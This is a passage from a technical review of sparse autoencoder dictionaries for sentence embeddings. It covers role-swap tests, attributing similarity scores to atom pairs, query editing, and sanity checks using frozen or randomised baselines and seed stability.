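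*Feature Hedging* (2025) uses a test that would suit such a comparison. For each of seven tags from the Penn Treebank, a standard tagged corpus, it finds the k atoms that together best classify the tag. Setting k = 1 tests whether one atom is enough, and larger values show how many atoms the information is spread across. The test uses parts of speech because they are very general concepts, which absorption should affect most. An atom for plural nouns that lost activations to narrower atoms through absorption would have high precision but low coverage, which the share in Tehenan and colleagues' table would not show.

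### The dog and the cat

Even perfect grammatical atoms would not be enough to recover who did what to whom from a pooled vector. Take the sentences "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", and an ideal dictionary with one atom for each word and one for each role. In the first sentence, the token "dog" activates the atoms for dog and subject, and "cat" activates those for cat and object. In the second, "dog" activates dog and object, and "cat" activates cat and subject. If all weights are 1, the average is the same for both sentences:

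s = ⅕ (2d_the + d_dog + d_chased + d_cat + d_subject + d_object)

The code shows that there is a dog, a cat, a subject and an object, but not which animal is the subject. The token codes do show which, because they list each word's atoms separately, but a search engine usually stores only the average. Atoms for combinations, such as "dog as subject", would solve the problem, but a dictionary covering 1,000 nouns and three roles would then need 3,000 atoms instead of 1,003, one for each noun and role.

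Real embeddings of the two sentences are not identical, because attention gives "dog" a somewhat different vector in each. A decomposition could still lose the difference. If Δ is the difference between the two embeddings and Δ̂ the difference between their reconstructions, the share that the atoms keep is

1 − ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Two sentences with swapped roles contain the same words, so the difference between their embeddings, Δ, is probably short. A dictionary could therefore explain over 90% of the variance in a whole collection and still explain almost none of Δ. Computing the share of Δ it explains for a set of role-swapped pairs would test directly whether the atoms preserve roles.

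The embeddings also need testing, because atoms can't recover a distinction that the model doesn't make. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) tests language models with a design that would also suit embeddings. It compares a base sentence, "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that has the same meaning, "the author was saved by the lawyer", and a swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer". The base sentence's vector should be closer to the passive version's if it represents the event, and closer to the swapped version's if it mostly reflects words and sentence structure.

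In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on embedding models across more than 275 languages. They converted English sentences into meaning graphs, swapped the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on), and generated new sentences from the altered graphs. A model passes if a translation of the original sentence is closer to the original than to the altered sentence, so random guessing scores 0.5. Each of the three collections had between 333 and 377 role swaps. No model got every pair right. Added negations were always the easiest change to detect, while role swaps were about as hard as replacing a word with its opposite or with a more general term.

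These scores may overstate how well the models track roles. The software rewrites the whole sentence, sometimes oddly. For example, it turned "the effect the team was looking for" into "the effects that the tide looks at". A model can reject such a sentence because its wording has changed, without representing who did what. Performance also fell with length. In one collection, it was 16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although the software changed only one sentence in each paragraph.

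### What probes read from whole sentences

A sentence vector can also seem to encode grammatical roles when it only encodes counts of word forms. Conneau and colleagues built ten probing tasks for sentence vectors, each with 100,000 training sentences. One of their baselines averages fixed word vectors, so it ignores word order.

| Task | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Best trained encoder for translation |
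|---|---|---|---|
| Have two neighbouring words been swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 50.0 | 82.1 | 91.4 |
| Is the object singular or plural? | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.7 |

Probes on the averaged vectors can't detect swapped words, but they do well at predicting whether the subject is singular or plural. This is because words in the same sentence tend to agree in number and tense. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's number was also the most common number among all the nouns, and the corresponding figure for tense was 95.2%. A probe can therefore do well by counting plural nouns, without identifying the subject. Similarly, an atom that fires on sentences with plural subjects may only be detecting plural nouns, so a good test would use sentences where the subject and the other nouns differ in number.

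A network can also score high without training. One recurrent network with random weights reached 85.8% on subject number, using the same word vectors as input. So a successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model learned to represent grammar.

### Where phrase structure is in the vector

In *Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification*, Nastase and Merlo (2024) asked whether grammatical information occupies particular parts of a sentence vector. They generated artificial sentences with a subject, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase. Each noun phrase can be singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the subject, which gives 14 patterns. They used the output for a special start token of Electra, a general language model, as the sentence vector.

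The vector's 768 numbers are arranged in a grid of 32 rows and 24 columns. A network computes 240 signals from six regions of this grid and compresses them to five numbers. It then has to produce a vector from these five numbers that matches the vector of a different sentence with the same pattern better than the vectors of six sentences with other patterns. The network is not given the name of the pattern, but it has to extract the pattern to succeed.

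The full network had an F1 of 0.997. The sparse version, in which each of the 240 signals can affect only one of the five numbers, still had an F1 of 0.977. The network can therefore identify the pattern even when it can combine signals in very few ways. About a third of the signals (83) did not differ between patterns. Among the rest, the largest differences came from the lower part of the grid, many of them from its last two rows, which hold 48 of the 768 coordinates.

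This is surprising if grammar runs through all the coordinates. However, the reason to expect grammar to be spread out this way applies to models trained only for good cosines, and Electra was not trained that way. The regions also follow from the shape of the grid and a filter size taken from earlier work. Nastase and Merlo did not search for narrower locations. With only 14 patterns, the network may also rely on simple cues. On a harder puzzle about subject-verb agreement, the sparse version did worse when trained on examples with very varied vocabulary. On puzzles about semantic roles, such as the difference between loading hay onto a cart and loading a cart with hay, making the network sparse caused no large drop in performance.

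In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) later repeated the pattern test with three vectors per sentence: the average of the token vectors, the start token's vector and the vector of one random token. For BERT and Electra, all three worked very well, and the random token did better than the start token. A single word's vector can therefore reflect the structure of the whole sentence. An atom that fires on a noun may represent something about a phrase elsewhere in the sentence, and tags for that noun alone would not reveal this.

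The cosine between Electra's start-token vector and the average of its token vectors is close to 0, yet a network trained on one could detect the pattern in the other. Cosine similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether two vectors, including an embedding and its reconstruction, contain the same grammatical information. The test failed on a third model, DeBERTa. Nastase and Merlo also cite earlier experiments suggesting that the vectors contain cues, such as phrase boundaries and number, rather than the pattern as an abstract unit. They excluded models trained for sentence similarity, so these results may not apply to the embeddings that search engines use.

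### Grammatical atoms for whole sentences

Atoms learned from whole-sentence vectors need a different comparison, because they fire on sentences and a sentence has no part of speech. Shin and Kim report that some of their atoms match syntactic categories, but the same language model that labels the atoms also assigns the categories. One atom in the category "Syntactic/Token" fires on sentences containing the number 21, which reflects vocabulary more than syntax.

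Researchers could use a parser to check such atoms against properties of the sentence, such as whether it is a question or has a passive verb. Their atom for "there is" is a good candidate. Its top sentences include "What else is there?" and "There has to be something better", so it seems to respond to the construction in different word orders. Dependency tags distinguish this use of "there" from "there" as a place, so researchers could measure the atom's precision and coverage over all 3.8 million sentences and check whether it stays inactive on sentences like "She lives there".

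## Using atoms to explain and change similarity scores

Labels and grammatical tags describe one text at a time, but a search engine ranks documents by comparing the query's vector with each document's. Explaining a match therefore requires working out how the atoms of the query and the document combine into one score. The same algebra predicts how editing an atom's weight changes the score.

### Splitting a score over pairs of atoms

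Suppose a query has the code z and a document has the code w. Their rebuilt vectors are q̂ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ and ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ, and multiplying them out gives

q̂ · ŷ = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢwⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

The dot product of the two embeddings sums one term for each pairing of an active query atom with an active document atom. The cosine divides this sum by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A shared atom contributes zᵢwᵢ to the sum, because dᵢ · dᵢ = 1. The terms that pair different atoms are all zero only if those atoms are perpendicular.

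*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) uses this simple case. It expresses word vectors in coordinates found by independent component analysis, with no more axes than the vectors have dimensions. The cosine between "ultraviolet" and "light" is then a sum of one product per axis, so a reader can see how much the axis for spectra contributes.

If a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, its atoms can't all be perpendicular to each other, so a list of shared atoms can miss much of the score. For example, if two texts had the two codes for (0, 1, 1) given earlier, √2 a₄ and a₂ + a₃, their cosine would be 1 even though they share no atoms, and the whole score would come from cross terms.

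Two texts with 32 active atoms each have 1,024 pairs of atoms between them. If they share five atoms and all weights are 1, the shared atoms contribute 5. In Shin and Kim's dictionary, the average absolute cosine between atoms is 0.041. If the other 1,019 cosines are positive and negative equally often, they mostly cancel and total about +1.6 or −1.6. But if they average +0.01, they add about 10, twice as much as the shared atoms.

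The extreme case occurs in models that embed images and captions in one space. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, describe dictionaries in which each atom fires only for images or only for text. A photo and its caption then have similar embeddings but no atom in common. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, found that almost all atoms were of this kind in the four models they studied. To see which atoms connect images and captions, they calculate each pair of atoms' average contribution to the score by averaging zᵢwⱼ over matching images and captions and multiplying by dᵢ · dⱼ.

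If the decoder adds a constant vector b, it contributes ‖b‖² to every score, plus terms that pair b with each text's atoms. Suppose, as before, that the mean accounts for 0.7 of the squared length of E5's vectors. If b is close to the mean, ‖b‖² contributes about 0.7 to a score of 0.85. This contribution is the same for all documents, so it doesn't affect their order, but counting it or leaving it out greatly changes the percentage of the score attributed to an atom.

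*Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) measures how much accuracy a search loses when it scores documents only by the atoms they share with the query. The researchers trained a Top-k autoencoder on BGE embeddings, with an extra loss that keeps the scores between queries and relevant documents close to their original values. The table shows MRR, the rank-based measure used earlier.

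| | Web passages | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| Rebuilt vectors, 128 active atoms | 0.346 | 0.341 |
| Shared atoms only, 128 active atoms | 0.331 | 0.298 |
| Rebuilt vectors, 32 active atoms | 0.298 | 0.255 |
| Shared atoms only, 32 active atoms | 0.272 | 0.242 |

On web passages with 128 active atoms, rebuilding the vectors lowers the score by 0.015, and dropping the cross terms and the constant lowers it by about the same amount again. When the dictionary was trained without the extra loss, the score for shared atoms fell to 0.276. An explanation based on shared atoms is therefore more complete for a dictionary trained with this loss.

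An incomplete explanation may still be enough to predict a ranking. Park and colleagues showed people a query and two passages, along with the labels and weights of their atoms, and asked which passage the model ranked higher. People were right 90% to 94% of the time. In the most informative version, the model's top 1,000 left out the correct passage but included the other one, which was not marked as correct. People judging only relevance would tend to choose the correct passage, but 92.1% of answers matched the model's ranking.

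### Xetrieval

Shared atoms can also be too vague to explain a match. For a query about Karl Marx's account of profit and a passage on surplus value, an ordinary dictionary gave the shared labels "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, suggest that the specific reasons for a match can influence the score without being prominent enough in the embedding for a dictionary to recover them. Their system tries to bring these reasons out:

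1. A language model writes three texts about each of 11,796 training documents: a summary, a description of its purpose, and up to 20 questions with answers. The frozen search model embeds them.
2. Three small networks learn to predict these embeddings from the document's own embedding. A new document then has four vectors, the original and three predicted "views", without another call to the language model.
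3. A Top-k autoencoder with 256 active atoms learns one dictionary from the embeddings of queries, documents and generated texts.
4. The explanation lists the labels of all atoms that are active in the query and in at least one of the document's four vectors.

For the Marx example, the list includes "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". These labels are far more informative, but the last two atoms are inactive in the document's own code and appear only in the views, which the search engine didn't use to compute its score.

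Cai and colleagues therefore tested the selected atoms on the original embedding. They removed its components along the atoms' directions, rescaled the vector and recomputed its cosine with the query. This works even for atoms that the Top-k rule left out, because the embedding can still point partly in their direction. With the search model e5-large, removing the selected atoms lowered the similarity on all seven data sets, and the average drop was larger than when they removed the shared atoms of an ordinary dictionary. Keeping only the selected directions raised the similarity. Removing atoms that were active in the document but not shared with the query also raised it overall.

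The last comparison is a weak control. Atoms active in the query tend to point toward the query, so removing them from a document should lower the score. Removing unrelated content should raise it, since the rest of the document then makes up more of the vector. The comparison with the ordinary dictionary is better, but it also favours Xetrieval. Cai and colleagues equalised the number of atoms by taking all the shared atoms from the ordinary dictionary but only the most strongly active ones from Xetrieval's list. Comparing the strongest few from each would be fairer. The test also treats the atoms as a group, so it doesn't show how much each label contributes.

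The views also improve search when the system adds together the original score and the query's similarity to each view. For e5-large, this raised average ranking quality (nDCG@10 × 100) over the seven data sets from 61.5 to 64.2. Across six search models, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 12.9 points. The networks receive only the document's embedding, so the information must have been in it already. But if the views rank documents better than the original cosine, they must weight that information differently, so their atoms may describe a better score than the one the search engine computed.

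Cai and colleagues also used 30% of the queries to find atoms that relevant pairs share more often than irrelevant ones, and scaled these atoms' weights in both queries and documents. On the remaining queries, weakening the atoms made results worse on most data sets, while strengthening them kept results the same or improved them. Strengthening the same number of other atoms made results worse. The exception was a collection of short tweets on varied topics, where the same atoms are less likely to matter for many queries.

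### The effect of editing an atom

Setting the weight of atom j to zero in a query subtracts zⱼdⱼ from its rebuilt vector. The new inner product with a document y is

q̂′ · y = q̂ · y − zⱼ (dⱼ · y)

More generally, as O'Neill and colleagues show, raising an atom's weight zⱼ by δ adds δdⱼ to the rebuilt vector. Editing an atom is therefore the same as adding or subtracting a vector. Suppose zⱼ = 0.3 for a query, and two documents score 0.85 and 0.83. If their inner products with dⱼ are 0.2 and 0.05, setting zⱼ to zero lowers their scores to 0.79 and 0.815, which reverses their order. The effect depends on each document embedding's inner product with dⱼ, whether or not the atom is active in the document's code. Rescaling the edited query to length 1 doesn't change the order.

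Setting an atom's weight to zero doesn't remove its direction completely, because other atoms can overlap with it. The vector (0, 2, 1) has the code a₂ + √2 a₄. Setting the weight of a₂ to zero leaves (0, 1, 1), whose inner product with a₂ is still 1, down from 2. The projection that Cai and colleagues use would remove this remainder too.

Search tools can make such edits without a dictionary. *flexvec* (2026) moves a query toward the average embedding of a group of documents, or suppresses a concept by subtracting each document's similarity to an unwanted direction. The suppression step has the same form as the formula above. A dictionary adds many directions that are already labeled.

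### Editing searches

O'Neill and colleagues tested such edits on 50 literature searches in astronomy and 50 in machine learning. For each query, they set one active atom to zero and gave an inactive one a positive weight. They used only atoms whose labels predicted activations very well. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and chose from five options which topics had become stronger or weaker. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change.

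A stronger edit is easier to detect but moves the query further from the original, so O'Neill and colleagues compared the methods at equal cosine similarity to the original query. At a cosine of 0.75, editing atoms was about 20% more accurate than rewriting. Editing whole feature families was about as accurate as editing single atoms, but it beat rewriting only when the edit weakened a topic.

The edits must have been strong to reach a cosine of 0.75. If the query has length 1 and the added atom is perpendicular to it, the atom needs a weight of about 0.88. Active atoms in the three main dictionaries have average weights of 0.05 to 0.13, so the added topic would be 7 to 16 times as strong as usual. The test also didn't measure whether the new papers still answered the query. A rewritten query may keep more of the searcher's intent than you would expect from its cosine.

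Kang and colleagues measured relevance and found that results improved when they strengthened the atom most active in relevant documents, until the edit became too strong. This shows that a well-chosen edit can help, but they chose the atom using the correct answers, which a real search engine wouldn't have. For a query about the main focus of a university education, strengthening an atom for employment raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three, and strengthening an atom for learning raised the number of learning-related documents from three to five.

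In the first of Shin and Kim's four example searches, the query is "The updated safety guidelines applied only to heavy machinery operators." Setting the atom "Industrial Safety" to zero dropped the top result, a sentence about safety and equipment maintenance, to ninth place. Sentences about regulations rose, including one on rest breaks for drivers and one on permits for film crews. The sentence on film permits has little to do with the query beyond a change in rules.

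In another example, Shin and Kim remove the atom "Climate Change Awareness" from a query about a policy shift on carbon tax credits. All three sentences that mention carbon taxes or carbon markets drop out of the top five, and one about privacy complaints enters. The edit removed much of the query's subject, which suggests that the atom's direction is broader than its label.

These examples also mix two changes, because the edited searches remove an atom and also replace the query's full embedding with a rebuilt vector, which lacks whatever the atoms missed. Some results might have moved without any edit. In the earlier long-jump example, removing "Jumping Activities" left a sentence about the long-jump record holder Mike Powell in fourth place, and its cosine rose from 0.8445 to 0.8495. The cosine may have risen because rebuilding the query and removing an atom both brought the query closer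 to the mean vector, which is similar to every sentence's embedding. Searching with the unedited rebuilt vector would show which changes come from removing the atom. Subtracting zⱼdⱼ from the original embedding instead would avoid the problem.

### What a successful edit proves

These experiments show that moving a query along an atom's direction can shift results toward or away from a topic, but not that the embedding model built the vector from that atom. The formula holds for any direction, so an edit works whenever on-topic documents point further along that direction than other documents do. The fused atom for "red" and "square" would pass such a test even if it were labeled only "red", because removing it moves red things down the list. To test the model itself, a researcher could change the text, for example by removing the mention of safety, and check whether the embedding moves along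 the atom's direction.

The experiments also don't show that the atom works better than other directions. The simplest control is a random direction of the same size, but it is easy to beat. In 768 dimensions, nearly all random pairs of directions have cosines between about −0.11 and 0.11, so a random edit changes most scores very little. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also cautions that random vectors are an idealised comparison because real embeddings can be unevenly spread. To test for a consistent shift between human and machine-written texts, the paper randomly reverses the sign of each difference between their embeddings. This keeps the sizes and axes of the real differences but removes any shared direction.

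A stronger control is the average difference between on-topic and off-topic texts:

v = (1/N) Σ (xₙ − x′ₙ)

Here xₙ and x′ₙ are the embeddings of the on-topic and off-topic text in pair n. If v, scaled to the same length as the atom's edit, changes the results just as well, the dictionary's only advantage is that it doesn't require collecting examples. The texts in a pair must otherwise be alike. *CG-Probes* (2026), which finds such directions in embeddings of patients' questions, warns that differences in length, register or writing style can also add up in v. Its pairs therefore share a topic and differ in the grade of the property under study, and its prompts ask for matching length and register.

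Methods that learn from labelled texts are another way to remove a property. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses one to erase an unwanted signal from document embeddings, and reports that search quality on legal and news tasks didn't get worse. Shin and Kim's edits could be compared directly with this method.

Researchers edit the internal vectors of language models to change the generated text. *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at this task. In response, *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that many atoms respond to the input but have little effect on the output, and that choosing atoms by their effect gives better results. These findings may not apply to embeddings, where an edit changes the similarity score directly instead of passing through further layers.

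A third control is to encode the edited vector again and see which other atoms changed. O'Neill and colleagues found that strong edits often also activated related atoms. They tried to correct this by adjusting the whole code so that the re-encoded vector would have the intended weights. Over ten steps, this reduced the mismatch when they added an atom but not when they removed one. The Top-k rule may partly explain this, because when one atom drops out, the atom with the next-highest activation usually takes its place.

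## Whether an atom means what its label says

Park and colleagues describe the aim of dictionary learning as identifying "underlying true features actually used by neural networks". Nobody has a list of the true features of any embedding, so researchers can't compare atoms with them directly. Every test on real embeddings, including label scores, grammatical tags and edited searches, is therefore indirect. It checks for a property that a true feature should have, but other directions may have that property too.

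### Recovering planted features

Artificial data avoids this problem, because the researchers choose the features themselves and can check whether a dictionary finds them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and generated vectors as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random strength. Each vector contained about 20 features. The team trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder with 3,200 atoms and 20 active atoms per vector, matching the true feature counts. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine between its direction and some atom's direction was above 0.8.

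When all the true features were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each atom) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but Top-k recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore did not show which dictionary had recovered more of the true features.

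Almost all the recovered features were among the most common ones, so the percentages make the result look worse than it would be for a reader. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The missing features are the rare ones, which in a collection of sentences would include most names and specialised topics.

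Top-k's success also depends on choosing the right k. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another synthetic experiment in which Top-k recovered 98.4% of the features at k = 20 but 23.4% at k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for real sentences, and it probably varies from one sentence to the next. Shin and Kim used k = 32 throughout and acknowledge that they did not look for the best setting.

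### Dictionaries with random parts

Real vectors need a different approach. If a high score shows that a dictionary has learned meaningful atoms, then a dictionary that cannot learn them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on token vectors from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with three frozen baselines:

- **Frozen atoms:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
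- **Soft-frozen atoms:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder rows stay random, while the atoms and the activation threshold learn.

Besides explained variance, the table shows two kinds of test. Probing selects the one or five atoms that best separate texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well a classifier performs using only those atoms. Causal editing replaces some of the atom weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The language model should then place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there. The results are for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma, with 73,728 atoms and an average of 160 active.

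| | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure. That baseline scored 0.69 on one-atom probing, against 0.72 for the trained dictionaries, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. Predictions from the labels were right 87% of the time for soft-frozen atoms and 90% for trained ones. These gaps are small, but no single baseline comes close to the trained dictionaries on every measure. Across models, layers and designs, with three training runs each, the trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and significantly higher probing and editing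 scores in 41 of 60.

The strongest baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A soft-frozen atom can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is a perpendicular direction that training can choose freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Training can therefore point u at a feature and give the atom a cosine of about 0.6 with it, while a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02. This learned part seems to matter. The causal editing score is 0.56 when the atoms are random directions and can't move at all, 0.68 when they must keep a cosine of 0.95 with their start, and 0.73 at 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues are right that such atoms cannot line up closely with true features, but the atoms may still have learned a good deal about them.

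When the atoms are fully frozen, the encoder still learns, and it determines when each atom fires. A label describes when an atom fires, so it may be accurate even though the atom's direction in the vector space is arbitrary. Freezing the encoder tests labels more directly, because it fixes in advance which direction triggers each atom. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of atoms scoring above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5).

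The label test may also have been too easy. It used 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones for each atom, and such balanced tests favour broad labels. One label for a frozen variant, for example, was "terms related to measurements and quantities". Using inactive passages that also mention quantities might have separated the trained atoms from the frozen ones more clearly. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems right.

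### What carries over to sentence embeddings

There seems to be no published frozen baseline for sentence embeddings, so the gap between trained and frozen dictionaries there is unknown. Most sentence dictionaries use Top-k, including those of Shin and Kim and of Cai and colleagues. Top-k did well on artificial data, but that offers little reassurance, because on Gemma's token vectors its frozen variants again came close to the trained version.

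For explained variance, a rough calculation suggests that training matters a great deal. Shin and Kim have 12,288 atoms in 1,024 dimensions. If the atoms were random, the one closest to a given embedding would have a cosine of about 0.12 with it and remove about 1.5% of its squared length. Thirty-two such steps would remove

1 − (1 − 0.015)³² ≈ 38%

The trained dictionary explains 93%. The estimate assumes that embeddings have no preferred directions, but they do, so random atoms concentrated in those directions would do better, as they did on Gemma. Even so, frozen atoms are unlikely to explain close to 93% with so few active at once.

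Label scores are more doubtful. In the intruder test by Park and colleagues, learned atoms were much more readable than the embedding's own coordinates, which are close to arbitrary directions. A frozen dictionary would be a harder baseline to beat, because it has thousands more directions and activates only the few that best fit each text.

The right way to freeze a dictionary also depends on its design. In Shin and Kim's autoencoder, each encoder row equals its atom, so freezing the atoms also freezes the encoder and leaves only the constant vector to learn. In O'Neill and colleagues' autoencoders, the encoder rows and atoms are separate, so the encoder could still learn when each frozen atom should fire, which would make this baseline harder to beat than the first.

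The low average cosine between the atoms of Shin and Kim needs no experiment, because the baseline follows from geometry. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions are approximately normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d, which gives the average absolute value mentioned earlier:

√(2 / (πd)) = √(2 / (π × 1024)) ≈ 0.025

Shin and Kim's three dictionaries have average cosines of 0.037, 0.039 and 0.041, rising with size. A dictionary of random directions would have a lower average than all three. Shin and Kim also selected atoms for labelling by their low average cosine, and they take the many coherent labels as confirmation that this filter finds atoms with a single meaning. But random atoms would pass the filter too, and Shin and Kim do not report how often the rejected atoms would have received a label.

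Cosines are more informative for atoms that should be related. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng and colleagues compared atoms that detect words beginning with "a" or with letter pairs such as "ab" and "ap". The median cosine between these atoms was 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 atoms and 0.008 in one of about 131,000. They suggest that each letter-pair atom in the smaller dictionary also had the shared "a" mixed into it. An average over all pairs of atoms would hide this difference because most pairs are unrelated.

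### Atoms from an untrained model

A frozen baseline puts random values in the dictionary. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) instead randomized the language model and trained the dictionary normally. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size, and in another they kept only the trained starting vectors for tokens. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so no word had a consistent representation.

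In the control, a judge given the labels predicted activations little better than chance. The randomised models often had label scores close to the trained model's, especially when the models were larger. A good label score therefore doesn't show that an atom reflects anything the model learned. The atom may instead reflect the text, since a random network still gives the same word a consistent vector, and a dictionary can recover the words from these vectors.

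Atoms from randomised models mostly fired on one token or a few. In the trained models, atoms in later layers fired on a wider range, which suggests that they represent something more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores fail to show such differences, not that dictionaries find nothing more in trained models.

The same experiment would be useful for sentence embeddings. An untrained encoder with mean pooling still outputs something like an average of arbitrary word vectors, so a dictionary could plausibly find atoms in it for "21", "Ajax" and "Ramones", which are all examples from Shin and Kim. O'Neill and colleagues' atom for critiques of theories would be much harder to find, because it fires on papers about quite different subjects. Embedding the same sentences with a randomised copy of the model would show which atoms depend on training.

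### Whether another run finds the same atoms

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random values set by a number called the seed. If the atoms were the model's true features, a different seed should lead to the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of Top-k dictionaries on the same vectors in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm then paired the atoms of the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine. An atom counted as shared if its encoder row and its direction both had the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

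For a dictionary of 32,768 atoms on Pythia-160M, 42% of atoms were shared across seeds. With nine seeds, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight runs. For 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew or used more active atoms, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than Top-k autoencoders.

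These figures are low if the aim is a single correct list of features, but they are far above chance. A random direction in Pythia's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with its best match among 32,768 other random directions. Matching across seeds can therefore identify the frozen baselines that do well on other measures. Two frozen dictionaries with different seeds would share practically no atoms, and even two soft-frozen atoms that had learned the same u would have a cosine of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The test requires seeds that actually differ. Paulo and Belrose learned that one widely used collection of dictionaries had the same seed throughout, which may have inflated the matches other researchers found between its layers.

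A good label doesn't guarantee that an atom will recur in another run, although shared atoms did score higher on average. One atom, labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a label score of 0.87, but the atom paired with it in the other run fired on unrelated text, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of what the model uses. An atom that appears in only one run could still be a real feature that the other run missed, so failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it.

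For text embeddings, the best evidence on stability comes from Peng and colleagues' comparisons across dictionary sizes and text collections. Between collections, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. Their baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and usually about 1%. Peng and colleagues also matched atoms between two embedding models, Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron, by how similarly the atoms fired on the same texts. Of about 131,000 atoms, 11,000 had a partner with a correlation of at least 0.7, including atoms for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs.

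This is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs on one model, since the two models have different weights and dimensions. But both dictionaries received embeddings of the same texts, and as the randomised models show, some atoms may come from the text alone. Recurrence also doesn't show that a label is right, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. An atom that activates on the name "Gibbs" could appear in every run, and the label "Gibbs sampling" would be wrong each time.

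### When a dictionary is unique

Two runs could also disagree because the vectors allow more than one equally good dictionary. Mathematicians have worked out conditions that rule this out. The first is that short codes must be unambiguous. Peng and colleagues require a constant γ > 0 such that

‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of weights v with at most 2k non-zero entries. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k active atoms, rebuild the same vector. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries and D(z − z′) = 0, so the condition forces z = z′. The earlier dictionary with four atoms in three dimensions fails for k = 2, because a₂ + a₃ and √2 a₄ are the same vector.

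The second condition is that every combination of k features occurs in the texts, with sufficiently varied weights. If both conditions hold and the vectors are exact sums of at most k features, earlier theorems show that no other dictionary with the same number of atoms and the same k fits them all. One of these theorems comes from the inventors of k-SVD. Peng and colleagues extended the result to dictionaries of other sizes.

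Real data can't meet the second condition literally. With 12,288 features and k = 32, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible combinations of features, but Shin and Kim had only 3.8 million sentences. Their dictionary also doesn't explain 7% of the variance, while the theorem assumes an exact fit. The theorem shows that a unique dictionary is possible in principle, but not that a given trained dictionary is the right one.

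The recovery theorem of Peng and colleagues is closer to practice, because it allows errors and dictionaries that are too small. It guarantees that a dictionary of m atoms includes feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (sum of the frequencies of all features beyond the m most common)

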